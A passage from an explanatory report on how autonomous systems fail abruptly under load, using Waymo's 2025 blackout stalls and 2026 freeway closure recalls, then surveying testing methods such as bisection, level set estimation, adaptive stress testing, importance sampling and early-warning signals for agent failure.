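Waymo's stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City staff called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The April rules require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

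In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo traced the trouble to its confirmation checks, which it had introduced early in its deployment and which had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

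The published totals can't show exactly how abrupt the change was. Even if every long stop happened at a dark light, such stops affected at most about 23% of the crossings, averaged over the whole day. If most of the stops came after 5 pm, the evening share would have been much higher. Accounts of the timing also differ. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing that problems with Waymo's cars began "almost immediately". Counts of crossings and long stops for each 15-minute period would help settle the question.

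#### How remote staff become overloaded

When cars share a pool of remote assistants, performance can drop sharply even if each car's driving is unchanged. Suppose ten assistants are available and each request takes one of them a minute on average, so together they can handle ten requests a minute. By standard queueing formulas, the average wait is under two seconds at six requests a minute and about 12 seconds at eight. Fewer than 1% of cars wait longer than two minutes at the higher rate.

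At 12 requests a minute, the queue grows by about two cars every minute. After ten minutes, a new request waits about two minutes for an assistant. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and a new request waits about six minutes. The 50% rise in requests has increased the share with long waits from almost none to almost all, although the cars drive as well as before and the assistants work as fast.

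Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). This is enough if cars need help at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need the same kind of help at once, while the rest of the fleet still needs its usual share. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests on the evening of the blackout, so outsiders can't calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

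Waiting cars can also increase the load, because a car that stops at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis, which may then send their own help requests. Staff may need to free particular cars before others can move, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. This is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

The number of dark traffic lights therefore isn't enough to measure load. A test with one car could show that it crosses a hundred dark junctions safely, and a small outage could show that a few dozen cars get quick answers from remote assistants. Neither would show what happens when hundreds of cars share the same assistants, so Waymo's experience with smaller outages was falsely reassuring.

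Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. Both changes should help in another power cut. An earthquake or flood could still cause a surge of requests for other reasons, and hundreds of stopped robotaxis could then block roads that people need for evacuation or rescue.

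The new reporting rules may cover only a small part of an event like this. The DMV's definition of an immobilisation refers to manual intervention, which includes a person driving the car away. If a stop counts only when somebody intervenes, companies would have to report the retrievals, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, but not the other 1,500 or so long stops.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars were too hesitant in the power cut, but on freeways in 2026 they drove into places they should have avoided. Waymo describes the first of these freeway cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

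A Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a ramp closure and into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

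The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect, because they all had driving software with the same weakness. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in that incident. On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states too. The DMV told KQED that the entries had continued despite the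 restrictions and corrections that followed the May events.

Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix when it was filed, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

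#### Why several cars made the same mistake

Cars with the same software and similar sensors are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas if one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may well read them correctly. The first car's error is therefore a reason to expect more until the company changes the software, closes the route or sends the fleet a warning.

These events don't show how steeply performance fell. Waymo's filing gives the number of cars that entered the closed lanes on 18 May, but not the number that passed the same cones and stayed out. Seven entries would be a failure rate of about 88% if eight cars reached the cones, but 1% if 700 did. The cone layout, signs and surrounding traffic also differed between sites, so the incidents can't be combined into a performance curve.

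They do show that fixing one version of a problem may leave others. The May events came after Waymo had responded to the closures in Phoenix, and the November events came after the software update. The fixes may still have prevented many entries, but this can't be checked because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after the update. Flooding also affected the fleet. In another recall, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road without stopping.

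Remote assistants are also less useful for this kind of failure. A car can request help when it detects that it is unsure, as at a dark traffic light, but nothing prompts a request when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. More assistants could have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they wouldn't by themselves have stopped cars from driving between the cones. Waymo's June update did make more remote help possible once a car had entered a freeway construction zone.

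### How a good average can hide abrupt failures

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. Potter reports that, by the company's figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than expected from comparable human drivers over the same distance. The figures cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026).

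The closure incidents are too rare to change that average much. The two closed-lane recalls involved at most 24 entries into closed lanes. Suppose each car drove two miles inside the closure, or 48 miles in total, and that those miles were 1,000 times as dangerous as Waymo's ordinary driving. We would expect as many injury crashes as in 48,000 ordinary miles, which is less than 0.02% of the distance in the crash record. Even a very dangerous failure can have almost no effect on the average if the cars seldom encounter the condition that causes it.

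The risk is different for a construction worker standing in the closed lane. It falls on a small group of people at particular places, and it could grow if Waymo drove more freeway miles or if roadworks became more common. An average over past driving predicts future safety only if the mix of conditions stays similar. Waymo's cars began driving on California's freeways only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles probably provide little evidence about safety at freeway closures.

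Crash figures also leave out harm that occurs without a crash. If a stationary car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and a patient died as a result, the death wouldn't appear in a comparison of injury crashes. The December power cut could therefore have caused far more harm without changing the 82% figure.

The average still matters. Based on these figures, more people would probably be injured if human drivers replaced Waymo's cars everywhere. Regulators can instead restrict the cars only in the conditions where they fail, as the DMV did when it barred them from freeways but still allowed them on other streets. This reduced the cars' *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which they may drive.

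An average also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or together. Suppose a city has two fleets of 1,000 robotaxis each. In the first, each car has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. In the second, no car ever stalls on its own, but about once in 1,000 days an event stalls all of them. Both fleets average one stalled car a day. The first would have ten or more on the same day only about once in 25,000 years, so a few tow trucks are enough. The second almost never needs a tow truck, but when it does, it has 1,000 cars to move at once.

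## Testing methods: searching for the conditions where performance collapses

Before release, a tester can control and measure the load. Nobody did this for public road records, so they can't locate a sharp drop. The simplest method is to raise one load in steps and count the successes at each step. This takes too many runs if there are many loads or failures are rare. Adaptive methods need fewer runs because they use earlier results to choose the next test.

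### Sweeping one load

In a sweep, the tester varies one load, holds everything else fixed and runs the system several times at each level. Widely spaced levels, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, show roughly where the success rate starts to fall. The tester then tries closely spaced levels in that range, as Song and Cai did after testing a coarse grid.

The number of runs limits how precise the results can be. With a true success rate *p* and *n* runs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many runs. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points for 20 runs and 5 points for 100. Measured rates usually fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so 20 runs could easily give any result from 30% to 70%.

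Chance can also produce a false cliff. Suppose a system's true success rate is 50% at each of 20 levels, and the tester runs it 20 times at each. The largest apparent drop between neighbouring levels will typically be about 30 percentage points. A tester who finds a steep drop should therefore retest the levels at both ends of it and measure the drop using only the new results.

#### Bisection

If success only declines as load rises, bisection can find the threshold with far fewer tests than trying every level. Suppose a software agent may have to search up to 1,024 files, and the tester wants to know where its success rate drops below 50%. The tester starts with 512 files. If the agent succeeds more than half the time, the threshold must be higher, so the tester tries 768. Otherwise the tester tries 256. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so about ten tests are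 enough. At 20 runs per test, that takes about 200 runs, compared with 20,480 for testing every level.

Bisection works especially well on a sharp drop in performance, because nearly every tested level is clearly on one side of the drop. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will almost never succeed in fewer than half of 20 runs, but an agent with a true rate of 60% will fall below half about one time in eight. When that happens, bisection discards the half of the range that contains the threshold and never retests it. With 100 runs, the chance of this mistake at a 60% success rate falls to about 1 in 60.

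A more serious problem with bisection is that an agent can fail at one load and succeed at a higher one. It might try to read 250 files one by one and fail, but write a program to search 500. Suppose it fails with 200 to 300 files and again with more than 800. If the first test uses 512 files, the agent succeeds, so bisection skips all smaller numbers and reports a threshold of 800. A sweep that doubled the load each time would have included 256 files and found the failures between 200 and 300.

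Bisection also doesn't measure how steep the drop is. To check for a cliff, the tester needs to compare success rates at two loads, one on each side of the threshold, with the distance between them chosen in advance. If the true success rates are 90% and 10%, 100 runs at each load will estimate the 80-point drop with a standard error of about 4 points.

### More than one load

Each additional load multiplies the number of combinations to test. With ten levels per load and 20 runs per combination, testing one load takes 200 runs, two loads take 2,000, and eight take 2 billion.

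Varying one condition at a time takes fewer tests than varying several together, but it can miss a sharp drop in performance. Suppose a robot works perfectly until the number of people nearby multiplied by its speed in metres per second exceeds 20, and then always fails. It normally operates around five people at 1 m/s. Raising only the number of people to 15 causes no failures, and neither does raising only the speed to 3 m/s. But with ten people at 2.5 m/s, the product is 25 and the robot fails every time.

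Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, measured a similar interaction for a simulated robot arm that picks up objects. Slippery objects are harder to hold, and heavy objects need more friction. Kim's formula for the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time, with an object of *m* kilograms, is

(1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*).

The formula puts the boundary at a friction of 0.49 for a 0.3 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. Starting with a 0.3 kg object and a friction of 1.0, a tester could lower the friction to 0.6 or raise the mass to 1 kg without crossing the boundary, but doing both would cross it. The formula is only a rough guide, because Kim's risk model gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful one in only 78% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

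Kim varied eight parameters without testing every combination. The first stage used Latin hypercube sampling. For 10,000 runs, this method divides each continuous parameter's range into 10,000 slices and uses each slice once. The second stage added 10,000 runs in the region where success averaged 30% to 70% for each parameter. This raised the risk model's score from 75% to 78%, though some of that gain may come simply from having more data. Using averages can also select the wrong region. For example, a friction value might average 50% because the arm always lifts light objects and never lifts heavy ones.

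### Level set estimation

Level set estimation maps which conditions are above a chosen threshold and which are below it. The algorithm by Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, starts with a list of possible test conditions, a threshold and a tolerance for error. It also needs a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates results at untested conditions from nearby tests and is less certain further from them. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

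1. For each undecided condition, calculate a range that very probably contains the true value.
2. If the whole range is above the threshold, allowing for the tolerance, label the condition "above". If it is all below, label it "below".
3. Test the undecided condition with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the range.
4. Update the model with the result.

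Suppose the threshold is an 80% success rate. A condition with a range of 75% to 95% has an ambiguity of 5 points, and one with a range of 60% to 98% has an ambiguity of 18 points, so the algorithm tests the second one next. It stops when every condition has a label.

Gotovos and colleagues proved that the labels are very likely to be correct within the tolerance if the real function behaves as the Gaussian process assumes. They tested the algorithm on measurements of internet delays and of algae in Lake Zurich. It clearly beat a method that always tests where the model's uncertainty is highest, because that method runs many tests on conditions whose values are far above or below the threshold.

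A tester with many computers can run tests in batches, but the most ambiguous conditions are often near-duplicates. The algorithm avoids filling a batch with near-duplicates by reducing the uncertainty around each chosen condition before it picks the next one. The original algorithm takes numerical measurements, but tests of AI systems often give only a pass or a fail. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham et al., 2022) adapts the approach to pass-or-fail results.

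#### Smooth models blur a cliff

Gaussian processes usually assume that similar conditions give similar results, which isn't true where performance drops sharply. If a robot always succeeds with 10 people and always fails with 11, a smooth model may fit a gradual decline from 8 people to 13. It would then predict some success with 12 people, although the robot always fails there.

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, measured how much this matters. They scored each method's map from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms. On a model of a ball that rolls over two hollows until it settles in one of them, a Gaussian process method closely related to level set estimation never reached a score of 0.97 within 250 simulations. On a model of a genetic switch that settles into one of two states, the Gaussian process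 methods did not reach 0.95 in any of 200 repeats.

Betti and colleagues got better results from a classifier, which only has to separate two kinds of outcome. However, a classifier draws a boundary whether success falls from 100% to zero across it or from 55% to 45%, so the tester still needs repeated runs on both sides to identify a sharp drop. Their simulations also gave the same result every time for the same settings, which most AI systems do not.

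Two common methods concentrate tests near the estimated boundary. When the true boundary was very wavy, they left larger gaps between the estimated and true boundaries than random sampling did, because they kept testing the same stretches. Betti and colleagues' method spreads its tests along the boundary, but they warn that it may not discover a second, separate region. For example, a robot might fail both in dense crowds and in empty corridors with glass walls. A search that starts from the crowd failures may never reach the corridors, so testers should reserve some runs for conditions far from any known failure.

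### Boundary search for autonomous vehicles

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, developed a search for scenarios in which a small change flips the outcome. The tester supplies a simulator, the range of each setting, rules for scoring a run and a number of runs. After an initial random batch, the program generates many possible scenarios and compares each one with its nearest tested neighbours. It ranks them by

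(how much the neighbours' outcomes differ)ᵍ × (average distance to the neighbours)ᵛ,

where *g* and *v* set the balance between following up a known boundary and exploring new areas. For pass-or-fail results, the first term is the share of neighbour pairs with different outcomes. If three of five neighbours succeeded and two failed, six of the ten pairs differ, which gives 0.6. If all five succeeded, it is zero. The program runs the highest-ranked scenarios and repeats the process.

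The output is a set of *boundary pairs*, each with two very similar scenarios that have different outcomes. These pairs help engineers find the cause of a failure. In one pair, a simulated underwater vehicle followed almost the same path in both scenarios until it met a barrier, which it got around in only one of them. An engineer can then examine what differed as the vehicle approached the barrier.

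Mullins compared the search with a *space-filling* design, which spreads a fixed set of tests evenly. On an artificial problem with two settings, one version of the search covered nearly all the boundaries with fewer than half as many tests. With three settings, another version needed more than 10,000 tests to cover 90% of the boundaries, while the alternatives covered about half as much.

Settings that don't affect the outcome reduce this advantage. When Mullins added as many as ten of them to the three-setting problem, the basic search became about as inefficient as the space-filling design. A version of the search that estimated each setting's importance and gave less weight to the unimportant ones lost only about 15% of its precision.

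The gain was smaller in a realistic test with 18 settings, including the start time and the positions of obstacles. After more than 800,000 valid simulated missions with each method, the search brought the scenarios in boundary pairs only about 10% closer together on average. But it found rare kinds of boundary more often, raising their share of the samples by at least half. Mullins gave the vehicle poor decision-making software so that it would fail in varied ways. Boundaries may be harder to find in a system that rarely fails.

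### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. Any car can crash if an oncoming driver swerves at the last moment, so testers learn little from finding a crash that is merely possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find likely ways for aircraft to come dangerously close to each other.

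The tester supplies a simulator, a definition of failure and the probability of each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the basic loop, in which a search program chooses the disturbances for the next moment and the simulator lets the system react. The simulator then reports how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure occurred. The search program learns by reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices to earn more reward.

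The search receives a higher reward for likely disturbances. If a run ends without a failure, the standard reward also subtracts the *miss distance*, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). For two aircraft, this could be how far apart they stayed, so the search loses less reward for a near miss.

Suppose one crash requires a gust that occurs once in a million flights, and another requires three independent sensor errors that each occur once in 50 flights. The chance of all three errors is 1 in 125,000, so the second crash is eight times as likely, and a successful search would return it. To look for a sharp drop in performance, a tester could repeat the search at several loads and find where ordinary events first become enough to cause a failure.

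The choice of search program affects which failures testing finds. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it found them more efficiently. Lee and colleagues designed a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. A developer could use this to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

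The method works less well when no useful miss distance exists. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that a program rewarded for likely events may learn to choose only ordinary ones and never find a failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm built for problems with few intermediate rewards. In a simulation of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, it found failures without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, including in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve. Go-Explore could help test systems that fail abruptly, because they may produce few near misses to guide the search.

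A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Lee and colleagues contrast such searches with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model never fails but is hard to apply to large, complex systems.

### Making rare failures common

You can't directly use the failures a search finds to estimate how often the system fails in normal use, because the search targets difficult cases. *Importance sampling* solves this by making dangerous events more common in tests and then giving each one less weight. If *P* is the probability of a test scenario in normal use and *q* is its probability in the test, a failure counts as *P*/*q* of a failure.

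Suppose a car abruptly cuts in front of the tested vehicle on 1 trip in 10,000, and the vehicle crashes in 20% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 1 in 50,000 trips. If the tester makes cut-ins happen on half of all trips, 1,000 trips should produce about 100 crashes. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in this test as in normal driving, so each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.02 crashes in 1,000 trips, which matches the true rate of 1 in 50,000. Ordinary tests would need about 5 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

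O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a simulation framework that uses importance sampling to test a complete self-driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its surroundings. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to test a car more efficiently. The other vehicles mostly drive normally, but a neural network decides when one of them should make a dangerous move and with what probability. Most moments of driving carry no risk and are almost useless for training the network, so Feng and colleagues removed them. These moments made up more than 99% of the time steps in their highway simulations.

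They counted how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
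| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Ordinary testing takes so many tests because this precision requires about 30 crashes. On the two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed about once in 6 million ordinary tests but once in 300 with the trained traffic. The table doesn't count the simulated driving needed to train the traffic. A developer can train the traffic once and use it to test several systems, because it also worked well on a second driving model.

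Importance sampling can badly underestimate risk if the test traffic almost never produces a certain type of crash. Most sets of tests will then contain no crashes of that type, and an occasional set will contain one with a very large weight. Feng and colleagues got estimates that were too low when they trained the traffic in a more standard way. The method also produces an average rate, so a tester looking for a sharp drop in performance has to estimate the rate separately at each load, such as each traffic density.

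### Recent searches in robots and language models

*WorldFailBench* (2026) applies boundary searches to robots controlled by vision-language-action models. It contains 120 boundary pairs from two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin and LIBERO. The researchers started with a scene in which the robot succeeded, then changed only the position, orientation or size of one object. On LIBERO they moved objects in steps of 2 cm, so they could locate a positional limit quite precisely. But because each pair varies only one factor, it can't show how two changes combine.

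*Where Success Breaks* (2026) uses the boundary for training. The robot's model runs in many simulations at once, with some randomness added to its movements, and learns from the successes and failures near the boundary. This training can move the boundary, so testers need to search again afterwards. Retesting the old boundary pairs would show whether the developer fixed the known failures, but not where the new boundary is.

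Failures are harder to search for in language models because there is no obvious way to measure how similar two questions are. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides a fixed number of tests between a broad search across topics and a local search around cases that seem likely to reveal failures, then groups the failures that seem to share a cause. This can show a developer what kinds of mistake a model makes, but not how its success rate changes with load. The share of tests that fail also isn't the model's failure rate in normal use.

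For software agents, a sweep or bisection is often more practical. Song and Cai's simulators and the tasks in LOCA-bench have a numerical load that a tester can raise without changing the rest of the task. Level set estimation could extend this to two or three loads at once, such as the amount of text and the number of tools.

### When the simulator is wrong

These methods need so many runs that testers mostly use simulators, and a boundary found in a simulator may lie elsewhere in reality. Mullins's team checked this by running five boundary pairs on a real underwater vehicle. Beforehand, they simulated many small variations of each scenario. Together, these simulations and the original search had predicted all the behaviours the team saw on the water.

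The exact boundaries were less reliable. The real vehicle was slower than the simulated one, and in two of the five pairs, both scenarios would have fallen on the same side of the boundary if the team had not reduced the starting fuel. Bad weather limited another pair to a single run, which matched the simulation. The simulator was therefore good at showing which failures to look for, but the team still needed real tests to find where they began.

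The gap in performance between simulators can be much larger. Kim trained a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 robot model that succeeded on 97.65% of tasks in LIBERO but failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator. A hand-written program completed all 68, so they were feasible. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the industrial scenarios also differed from the household tasks in LIBERO, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

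Combining real hardware with simulated surroundings avoids some of these errors. In Feng and colleagues' track tests, a real car drove on a real road while software added virtual traffic. The car's steering and braking were real, and the dangerous moves put nobody at risk. But such a test can't fully show how well the car's sensors detect real vehicles.

### Loads that nobody chose to vary

Each of these methods searches only the conditions that someone chose to include. Feng and colleagues describe six kinds of driving condition but mainly vary two, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. Temporary changes, such as roadworks, are a separate category. The traffic they trained could therefore test a car against millions of dangerous lane changes without ever showing it a row of cones, a situation Waymo's cars mishandled in 2026 when they drove past cones into closed lanes.

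Mullins found that irrelevant loads can make a search much less efficient, so adding every imaginable load isn't practical. Testers can start with a long list of loads, run a small, evenly spread set of tests to estimate which ones matter, and then search those more closely. But the first stage can miss a load that matters only in combination with another, or only beyond the range tested.

Some loads arise only when many machines operate at once, so a test of one machine can't reveal them. A simulation of Waymo's service in San Francisco would have had to include the whole fleet and a limited number of remote assistants to find the point at which the assistants became overloaded.

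## Testing methods: warning signs that appear before the collapse

To find a sharp drop in performance directly, testers have to push the system past it, which can be too expensive or dangerous. For example, they can't black out a city to see how robotaxis perform. They would like to predict the drop from tests that stop short of it, either by extrapolating the performance curve or by finding another measurement that changes before performance drops.

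### Why extending the curve can fail

Suppose an agent succeeds on 82% of 20-step tasks and nobody has tested it on longer ones. Both of these curves pass through that result:

| Steps | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 91% | 82% | 74% | 67% | 55% |
| Weibull curve with *k* at 3 | 98% | 82% | 51% | 20% | 0.5% |

On the Weibull curve, the expected number of errors grows with the cube of the length. A tester who wrongly assumes a constant hazard will expect 67% success at 40 steps, when the true rate is 20%.

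Shorter tasks don't help much. Even if testers know that the curve is a Weibull curve and that success at 20 steps is exactly 82%, 100 runs at 10 steps will typically include one to four failures. One failure implies 2% success at 40 steps, and four imply 38%. Testers can distinguish the two curves in the table much more easily at 30 steps, so they should test as close to the load they care about as they safely can.

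Real curves may not follow either formula. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) asked models whether two variables were equivalent, given a list of equivalent pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 4.4% of the time when the answer took one link, 58% when it took two and 85% when it took three. If the risk per link had been constant, the error rates for two and three links would have been about 9% and 13%. Similarly, nobody could have predicted where claude-fable-5's counting would fail from its near-perfect scores on shorter strings of letters.

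### Signals during a run

A warning sign can appear earlier in a run that later fails, in time to stop it, or at a lower load, in time to redesign the system or restrict its use. Both kinds must also be uncommon when nothing is wrong. If 5% of runs fail, and a signal appears in 80% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones, only about one in six alarms comes from a run that fails.

Researchers often score such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

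Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested the system's own confidence as a warning sign. Agents using five open-weight models researched hard questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. All were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete, and combining them didn't help.

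The agents often gave up one line of search and started another, so their early confidence was about an approach they later abandoned. On one set of questions, at least 87% of runs included such a switch. Confidence is therefore a poor early warning, though it is a good basis for deciding whether to retry a finished task.

A high AUROC can be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks, one of which an agent solved nine times in ten and the other only one time in ten. A predictor that assigns every run its task's usual failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 without using any information from the run itself. On a larger scale, such a predictor reached 0.945.

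Among runs of the same task by the same model, early predictions scored 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Li and colleagues' score of 0.85 comes from pooling different questions, so part of it may come from recognising hard ones. That ability could still help a tester looking for a sharp drop in performance, but only if it extends to tasks harder than any the system has tried.

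A model's internal activations may show signs of failure sooner than its behaviour does. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that activations predicted an agent's eventual failure before its behaviour was as informative. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested activation-based predictors and found them weak early in a run when the task was held fixed.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) used *probes*, small classifiers that read activations, to predict when a language model would get stuck repeating itself. On the models Apertus and Llama, the probes warned before more than half of the loops, and the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. On Mistral, they detected 99% of loops but flagged the text just before a loop no more often than earlier text. A probe with a high detection rate may therefore give no advance warning.

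A late warning can still save tokens. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026), failed runs that triggered a warning, often about a loop, used on average 47% to 64% of their tokens after the warning, depending on task difficulty. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate.

The accuracy of an agent's record of its surroundings has the same problem when used as a warning signal. Song and Cai found that accuracy fell two steps before an agent's first invalid action, but that finding comes only from runs that collapsed. An alarm based on accuracy would go off even when a record got worse and then recovered. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the true state, which a simulator provides but most real workplaces don't. Testers with a simulator could instead check whether records start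 to deteriorate at loads where the agent still completes its tasks, which would warn them before performance collapses.

### Signals at lower loads

Disagreement between repeated runs measures how unreliable a system already is. If it succeeds on a task 99% of the time, two runs will have different outcomes 2% of the time, rising to 18% if it succeeds 90% of the time. Increasing disagreement therefore mostly reflects falling success, but testers can measure it without knowing which answers are correct.

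Some disagreement between runs is normal. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two equivalent runs of a coding agent had different outcomes on 11.5% of 980 tasks, even with random sampling turned off. Agreement can also be misleading, because a robot arm that always reaches for an object's old position will fail the same way every time.

Repeated runs can improve an extrapolation, however. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is a quarter of the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in one. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that in METR's data the four-run length is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that doubling the length of a task roughly triples the expected number of errors. An agent with an 82% success rate on a 20-minute task would then succeed about 55% of the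 time on a comparable 40-minute task, instead of the 67% expected under a constant hazard. The forecast still assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested lengths.

Reasoning effort is a less useful warning sign because it can rise or fall. In Apple's puzzle tests, models wrote less as accuracy approached zero, when the collapse was already visible in the scores. Small models in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) wrote more as maths problems got harder, and more of their answers became unreadable. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), errors clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the hardest of three benchmarks.

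Reasoning can also get shorter when the question is no harder. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by half. This did little harm to accuracy on easy problems but more on harder ones. Whether shorter reasoning is a warning sign or a false alarm may therefore depend on the task.

A shrinking safety margin is a more promising warning sign when the tester knows what limits the system. If a robot's smallest clearance keeps shrinking as a room fills up, the tester can expect collisions soon, even if none have happened yet. But the margin has to measure the limit that the system is approaching. A robot can keep plenty of clearance from walls while its planner is about to run out of input slots for pedestrians. BARN's difficulty predictor forecast travel times, not the density at which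 robots would start to fail.

### Critical slowing down

Some abrupt changes in nature have general warning signs. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called *critical slowing down*. Similarly, a ball in a bowl takes longer to roll back after a nudge as the bowl becomes shallower.

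Suppose random nudges arrive at regular intervals, and a share *a* of the system's displacement *y* remains when the next one arrives. Then

*y*ₙ₊₁ = *a* *y*ₙ + σεₙ,

where σ is the typical size of a nudge and εₙ is a random number with variance 1. The variance of *y* is σ²/(1 − *a*²). It is 1.3σ² when *a* is 0.5, 5.3σ² when *a* is 0.9 and 50σ² when *a* is 0.99. As recovery slows, *a* approaches 1, so the fluctuations grow and each measurement becomes more like the one before. In a simulated harvested population, the standard deviation was nearly six times as large close to the tipping point as far from it.

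*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) tested this on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years and compared the lake with an untouched one next to it. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

The theory applies to a system that returns to a stable state after small disturbances and approaches its tipping point gradually. A sudden large shock can cause a shift without any of these signs. The signs can also appear before a steep change that isn't a true tipping point. Whether they appear can also depend on what is measured. In a model from *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), successive values of one variable became more alike near the tipping point, but successive values of its rate of change did not.

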